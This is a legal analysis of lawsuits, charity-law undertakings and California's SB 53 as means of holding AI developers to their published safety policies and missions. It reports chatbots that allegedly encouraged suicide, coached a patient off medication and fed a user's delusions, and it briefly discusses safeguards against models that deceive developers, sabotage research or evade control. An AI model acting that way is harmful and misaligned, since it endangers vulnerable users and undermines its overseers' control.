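The same document can support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or approved the conduct. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto car because Ford's crash tests had revealed a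 weakness in the fuel system and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes. A safety framework that executives signed and then overrode could provide similar evidence. A framework that they tried to follow would help the company, because an honest failure is not malice.

California's rule against using later precautions to prove fault may limit the state's own case against OpenAI, but the rule has exceptions and limits. A claimant can use a later precaution to show that the precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that, or to contradict a witness. The rule covers only the precaution itself, so a company's description of what went wrong may be admissible even if it appears in the same announcement. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court also held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability, where the claimant has to prove a defect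 but not carelessness. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would fix a dangerous product even if the fix could be used as evidence against it, to avoid more injuries and lawsuits.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling in a chatbot death case did not depend on any promise. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, the founders' former employer, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of talking to fictional characters on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. Her complaint cited the app's earlier rating as suitable for children of 12. It also alleged that Google had once declined to release the founders' chatbot because it fell short of Google's own safety standards. Garcia used that internal standard as evidence of what Google knew.

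In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She wrote only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, so the rejection was provisional. On negligence, she accepted that the company could owe a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed the evidence about Google's standards.

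### The policies at issue in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August and added allegations in October. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) relies heavily on what OpenAI has published, above all the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave.

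The Raines trace three versions of OpenAI's rules on self-harm. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The first Model Spec, published in May 2024, five days before the GPT-4o model launched, required it to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The family argues that a reasonable company would have kept the original rule.

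The Raines' argument differs from the one in *Wright* because they are using an abandoned policy to show that a safer design was possible, and much of their criticism is of the policy that replaced it. They can also argue that ChatGPT broke the newer rules. The 2025 version still prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm, but ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam technical advice and offered to draft a suicide note.

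The old rule may have been narrower than the family suggests. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, which does not necessarily cover a teenager saying he feels suicidal. OpenAI could also argue that cutting off a person in crisis is dangerous, but that would not explain why a model should discuss suicide methods with them.

The revisions alone do not establish causation either. A rulebook describes what a company wants from its model, so the Raines will have to show that the revisions changed how GPT-4o answered Adam. They point out that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing is consistent with their account, but also with Adam's condition getting worse for other reasons. Training records and tests of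 the model before and after each revision would be better evidence.

OpenAI's testing promises are less closely connected to the death. The Raines, like Florida, allege that the company tested GPT-4o for only a week, and contrast this with the outside audits and expert evaluation that its Preparedness Framework required for high-risk systems. That framework mainly covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk under it. Altman's alleged part in rushing the tests may help the family more, as evidence of malice.

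The complaint also cites a pledge to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI actually promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Even if it broke that promise, the research was not a service to ChatGPT's users, and the missing computing power probably had little to do with how the chatbot handled a suicidal teenager. The main evidence of a breach is that Jan Leike, who had led the research, said his team was struggling for computing power. He said so publicly as he left the company, so the family may need his testimony.

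### What OpenAI knew about long conversations

OpenAI published a blog post on the day the Raines sued, saying that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company explained that ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

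OpenAI's own statement describes almost exactly what the family says happened. But OpenAI published it four months after Adam died and wrote only that it had learned of the problem "over time", which doesn't establish that it knew before his death. The *First Amended Complaint* leaves open whether the company discovered the flaw in its original testing or in the months after the launch. If OpenAI learned of it only in June, the post would still support the claim that the product was defective, but not the claim that OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger to Adam.

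The GPT-5 system card, published earlier that August, raises the same question. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts, even though it had designed the model for long conversations. OpenAI's internal test records would show whether they are right.

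Some of the family's evidence that the harm was foreseeable is about Adam himself. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. A company's general knowledge that some users are suicidal is much weaker evidence than warnings from its own software about a particular user. According to the complaint, however, the software gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of 0%.

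### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals do not necessarily contradict the family's case, since OpenAI's blog post described a chatbot that offers a hotline and later gives a harmful answer. Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is a more serious problem for the family, though California law requires them to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause.

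In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron reports that the company also cited its own terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI argued that Adam had broken those terms and attributed the harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

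The Model Spec makes the "unforeseeable" argument hard to defend, because a company that publishes detailed instructions for answering suicidal users plainly expects suicidal people to use its product. The misuse argument could still reduce the damages, since California juries divide responsibility according to fault, but they would judge Adam's conduct by what is reasonable for a 16-year-old.

### The related suits

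Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing".

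Four of the first eight cases also plead negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under that doctrine in California, breaking a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred creates a presumption of negligence. A company's breach of its own safety policy doesn't create that presumption, which is one reason for plaintiffs to also allege a crime, such as assisting a suicide.

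The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, cite the Model Spec in a suit filed in October 2026. Wan died in February after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication. Her parents point out that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they argue. The Raines make the same comparison with copyright.

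The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could make a strict rule, but it does not prove that a ban on medical guidance would have been reasonable. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and a ban would deprive them of useful answers as well as dangerous ones. A rule against writing schedules for stopping prescribed drugs would block far fewer useful answers. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model involved is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations.

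In other suits the victim was not the person using ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes claims by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. These victims can hardly claim to have relied on OpenAI's safeguards, so to use section 324A they would probably have to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the risk. OpenAI's August 2025 blog post said that it may refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but "may" leaves the decision to OpenAI, much as Wal-Mart had kept the right to inspect its suppliers' factories without promising to use it.

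In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend was a danger to her won a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account before she sued, and the order did not decide whether the company had been negligent.

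### Where the cases stand

Most of the California cases are now proceeding together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition on 3 February to bring 12 of them, including *Raine*, before a single judge. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also halted challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, which delayed any decision on whether the families' use of the Model Spec is legally sound. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Four more suits filed in October, including Gates's, are likely to join the coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

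Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in California state court and his in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state suit because the two estates' allegations about causation differ, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both the California and federal rules bar using precautions taken after an injury to prove negligence, but the federal rule also bars using them to prove a product defect. Adams's estate may therefore be able to cite OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 as evidence of a defective design, while her son's estate generally cannot.

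## Founding missions: promises in charters and to attorneys general

Under corporate and charity law, a claim can arise before anyone is hurt, because the issue is whether the people running an organisation are using it for its stated purpose. A family suing for negligence, by contrast, must connect a company's violation of its own policy to an injury.

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. This mission is also in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the document filed with a state to create a corporation, where it limits what the directors may do with the organisation's money and powers. On OpenAI's website, the same statement is only an aspiration that OpenAI could delete at any time.

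### Who speaks for a charity's beneficiaries

Directors who use a charity's assets for a purpose other than the charity's own breach their duties. A charity has no shareholders to sue them, and courts generally don't let members of the public sue, so enforcing those duties falls mainly to the state. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets in the state, even if the nonprofit that holds them is incorporated elsewhere.

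Neither attorney general needs to find a customer who was misled. In a 2025 letter to OpenAI's board, written after deaths linked to chatbots, the two said that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, MLex reported.

A broad mission is hard to enforce because it leaves directors a great deal of discretion. They could defend either releasing a powerful model early or withholding it as a benefit to humanity. A court can more easily stop directors from diverting charitable assets to themselves than tell them which release date would best serve humanity.

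### OpenAI's purpose and its Charter

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in December 2015 to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Its original certificate said the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" when applicable, and that it was not "organized for the private gain of any person". The statement about private gain is much firmer than the promise to "seek" to open source.

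The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, is a statement of principles and, despite its name, is not part of the certificate. Its most specific promise is that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

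For seven years the Charter was an ordinary voluntary commitment. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California that its new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter. In the agreement's words, the Charter "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A regulator can now cite the Charter as part of an agreement. However, the agreement refers to the Charter by its web address and does not list edits to it among the changes that require advance notice, so OpenAI may be free to revise the text.

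### What Musk said OpenAI had promised him

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, alleging that OpenAI had broken a "founding agreement". He dropped that case and sued again in federal court in August, and by November his complaint contained 26 claims. He argued that OpenAI had turned a charity into a closed, profit-seeking business. OpenAI and Sam Altman replied that they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

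Musk's contract claim required a court to infer an agreement from the parties' words and conduct. In October 2025, the judge made him choose between that claim and one for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of a benefit the defendant cannot fairly keep. He chose unjust enrichment, so no court decided whether the founders' statements had formed a contract.

The charitable trust claim became the centre of the case. A donor creates such a trust by showing an intention to do so and handing over property for a charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated she would be inclined to block OpenAI's conversion if Musk's donations had created a trust. But she refused to block it before trial. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but considered the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block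 OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence. The founders agreed in early discussions that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. In September 2017, during an argument over whether to add a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent word that he would also like to continue with the nonprofit structure.

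Expressing enthusiasm is not quite making a commitment, and Musk had already given most of the money by then. Brockman's private notes were more damaging. In November 2017 he wrote that he and his colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose, and that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Claimants alleging a fraudulent promise rarely have such direct evidence of the speaker's intent. The judge held that a jury could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive, though she was only deciding whether the claim should go to trial.

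OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to enforce a trust because he had given the money through intermediaries, including funds at Fidelity and Vanguard that legally owned it before passing it on. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor can sue to enforce the terms of a gift, even one made indirectly. She left the question of whether Musk had attached terms for trial. A gift can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said the terms of his gifts were that OpenAI would stay open source and nonprofit.

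Her ruling would help few other people. A donor who gives money for a stated purpose acquires an interest in how the charity uses that money. Someone who signs up for ChatGPT after reading the same purpose on a website has given nothing to the charity, and so does not acquire that interest.

### A verdict about the calendar

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the original 26. He therefore did not ask the jury to decide whether Brockman's notes proved fraud. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

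On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, so he needed to show that he could not have discovered the facts before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. He said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had publicly complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

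The jury was advisory, so its verdict took effect only because Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Such verdicts technically have "no standing" with an appeals court, a law professor said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The judge's finding does have standing, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of the facts. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult for Musk to win, according to Fortune (2026).

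Musk promised to appeal but could not do so automatically, because other claims, mainly about competition law, were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the trial claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case that covers events up to August, she had not yet done so and Musk had not filed an appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

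Musk lost because he missed a filing deadline that does not apply to California's attorney general, who generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. By the time of the trial, however, the attorney general had resolved his own concerns about the restructuring by agreement.

### The October 2025 undertakings

OpenAI originally proposed to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. Under pressure from Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, it kept the nonprofit in charge and converted the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It keeps control through Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

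Both attorneys general required more than a public announcement. Jennings made her decision not to object conditional on a list of commitments, and Bonta signed a contract-like document, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two lists largely overlap. The table gives the main safety terms, what might count as a breach, and a September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of the restructuring.

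| Undertaking | Possible breach | Advocates' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, PBC directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests | Directors accept a safety risk to protect revenue | Potentially noncompliant |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can approve or reject the PBC's actions on safety | The PBC acts without the committee's approval | Presumed compliant, but the contract is not public |
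| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | The PBC releases a model the committee has halted | Compliant |
| The committee's chair stays off the PBC's board but may attend its meetings and receives its safety information | The PBC withholds information from the chair | Presumed compliant |
| OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Hard to define, unless OpenAI stops trying | Partially compliant |
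| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | No such director by late October 2026 | To be determined |
| The PBC publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report | To be determined |

OpenAI can change the thresholds in its safety framework. The committee can halt a release even when a model meets them, so loosening the framework would not remove that power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had formally requested delays to two models and met no resistance. He did not say which models or what was wrong with them.

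The mission-only rule is the most demanding of these terms, and a breach of it is perhaps the hardest to prove. Not For Private Gain cites the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July after agents crashed an internal server. The rule governs what directors consider when they decide, so conduct that looks careless is not enough to show a breach. A claimant would need minutes or messages showing that directors knew of the risk and gave weight to money. If staff never told the board, the failure was one of oversight, which is a separate duty of directors.

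The memorandum does not define "safety and security" either. The term plainly covers a decision to release a model without a bioweapons test. Cutting the price of an existing model is plainly a business matter, but it might put a risky model into many more hands.

### Who can enforce the undertakings

Only California and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, and neither can end it alone. They agreed to take disputes to San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He made his agreement not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he could also argue that it no longer holds if that information was inaccurate. Delaware's conditions support Jennings's existing power to go to court on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

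The memorandum sets no penalty for a violation, which makes it weaker in that respect than the FTC's order against Facebook. It also gives ordinary people no right to sue under it, but they can complain to the attorney general or quote the undertakings as evidence in their own cases.

California has not yet tested these terms in court. It based its November 2026 suit on unfair competition and public nuisance. A claim for breach of the memorandum would depend instead on what OpenAI's directors considered and what the committee approved.

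### What a public benefit corporation must balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company, with no cap on its profits, that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Shareholders in an ordinary company might sue directors who gave up profit for the public good. The PBC form protects directors who make that choice, though it seldom requires them to make it.

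The statute does not rank the three interests. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that read the safety report, discussed it and chose to release the model anyway would usually meet that standard. OpenAI's certificate is stricter on safety questions, where directors must consider only the mission instead of balancing the three interests.

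Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At the $852 billion valuation OPB gave for OpenAI in May, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would qualify, which a few wealthy investors or a pension fund could easily hold.

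The public has no equivalent claim. Under Delaware law, a director owes no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. People harmed by an AI model can sue for negligence, but they cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. The shareholders who can sue may have profited from the decision they would be challenging.

A PBC's mission can change, too. By default, Delaware requires the board's approval and a majority of the shareholders' votes, as it does for other amendments to a certificate. OpenAI's nonprofit must also approve any change to its PBC's mission in writing, after giving California at least 21 days' notice.

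### Anthropic's Trust and who can overrule it

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC. Its certificate defines its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to guard that purpose. The Trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing and have no vote on most questions but let it elect a majority of the board. According to thezvi's examination of the registration statement, the arrangements for one of those seats are more complicated.

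Another share limits the Trust's power. The founders together control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters and come almost entirely from their pledges of stock to charity. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. The founders' control will eventually expire, leaving the Trust in charge, but thezvi doubts that the Trust is designed to make AI safe, saying it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

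Anthropic disclosed an override of this kind when it described the Trust in 2023. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic presented as a safeguard while the arrangement was still experimental. If the founders and employees follow the rules when they overrule the trustees, they break no promise, even if the trustees were right about safety.

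| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who guards the mission | A nonprofit that appoints the PBC's directors | A trust that elects a majority of directors |
| Who can override or remove that guardian | The nonprofit's board can give up its controlling shares | The founders and employees, acting together |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware, plus large shareholders | Mainly shareholders who meet the minimum holding |

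Anthropic has given no comparable public undertakings to an attorney general. It began as a company, so it never needed an attorney general's approval to convert from a charity. Its mission therefore depends more on the people who hold the votes. Public investors would find it hard to outvote the founders, which could protect safety well while the founders care about it, but much less if they change their minds.

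### How far the structures make a mission last

OpenAI's restructuring is good evidence that a legal purpose can constrain a company. The two attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI could not safely move charitable assets into a new company over their objections, and they used it to keep the nonprofit in control. A blog post about benefiting humanity would not have given them that leverage. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticized the result as contrary to the charity's mission, but still called it "a substantial improvement" on the first plan.

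The case against these structures is that formal control may not work in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its most important power and dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least then. In a May 2025 letter answering a petition against its plans, OpenAI had told Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

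The current arrangements have a similar weakness. In September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark does not prove that the nonprofit has abandoned its oversight, but it fits badly with an agreement that gives the nonprofit's committee the final say on releases.

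These structures seem to protect the mission best when the company needs someone's permission, as OpenAI did in 2025. They are much weaker in the weeks before a release, when the public cannot see what information directors receive and a court would hesitate to second-guess their decisions. OpenAI's planned share offering could require permission again. If it would materially reduce the rights of the Class N shares, the nonprofit must notify California at least 21 days before agreeing. The memorandum does not expressly give Bonta a veto, but he would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

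## State laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks

California's agreement with OpenAI binds only that company, and the state obtained it because OpenAI needed the state's consent. SB 53 covers every developer above a certain size. Each must publish a safety plan and can decide what it contains, but failing to follow the plan is a violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the earlier bill would have required annual independent audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and safety measures before training began, none of which SB 53 requires.

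### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains such a model needs a framework only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Companies with less revenue that train frontier models must still publish a shorter report on each release and tell the state about serious incidents.

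The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which have a two-part definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do so in one of three ways:

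- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A risk has to meet the harm threshold and also arise in one of the three ways, although some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, list the three ways as alternatives to the threshold. A chatbot that harms users one at a time is therefore outside SB 53, however many it harms.

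### What section 22757.12 requires

Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A good plan that stays inside the company does not satisfy this duty, and neither does a public plan that staff ignore. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

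1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
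7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

Developers must address each subject but can decide what to promise. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that promised outside testing "where appropriate" would cover the fifth subject. If it instead promised an outside test of every model, skipping one would be a violation, so a cautious lawyer would prefer "where appropriate."

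The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to get permission or give advance notice, so it could weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish the justification three weeks later. The section does not specify whether the new rule takes effect before the developer publishes it. The old version probably governs until then, because the developer must comply with the same framework it is required to publish.

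With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. For models it uses internally, the developer instead sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries.

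The section also bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also liable for misleading statements about whether they have followed their frameworks.

### The penalty and the good-faith exception

Under section 22757.15 of the same code, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement or failing to report an incident. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Because the section penalizes only large developers, a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but not face this penalty.

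Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, but private parties may still be able to sue under the UCL. Its "unlawful" prong lets them rely on many statutes that give them no right to sue, unless the legislature has barred such claims. A customer who lost money because a developer violated its framework could seek an injunction this way, though no court has decided whether SB 53 allows it.

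The exception in section 22757.12 for honest and reasonable mistakes applies only to a developer's statements, not to its duty to comply with its framework. Suppose a developer has promised two outside evaluations before each release, and its staff honestly count one by a sister company as the second. If the developer then announces that it followed its framework, the exception may protect the announcement, but it doesn't excuse the missing evaluation. A judge could still consider the honest mistake when setting the penalty.

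The attorney general would often need an insider's help to discover such a violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a breach of the law to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### The first public test: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

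The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which a High rating triggers safeguards. For cybersecurity, these include safeguards meant to catch a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developer or sabotages research, when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted online soon after the April 2025 revision, noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

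The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and says the company released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The table summarizes the dispute, based on *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) and the system card.

| Question | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards? | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods |
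| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI cannot prove that it did not, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work | No, according to proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts |
| Were the safeguards in place? | Apparently not | The framework did not require them |

OpenAI's system card largely settles the last question. The company monitored its staff's use of the model after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report on internal use would require. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on its answers to the first two questions.

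The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, but described some of the model's cybersecurity results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, found that it could not solve any challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but did not make the same assumption about autonomy.

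### Who decides what an ambiguous framework means

In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording of its framework was ambiguous and might suggest that any High rating in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the safeguards. It said it meant that the safeguards are necessary when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

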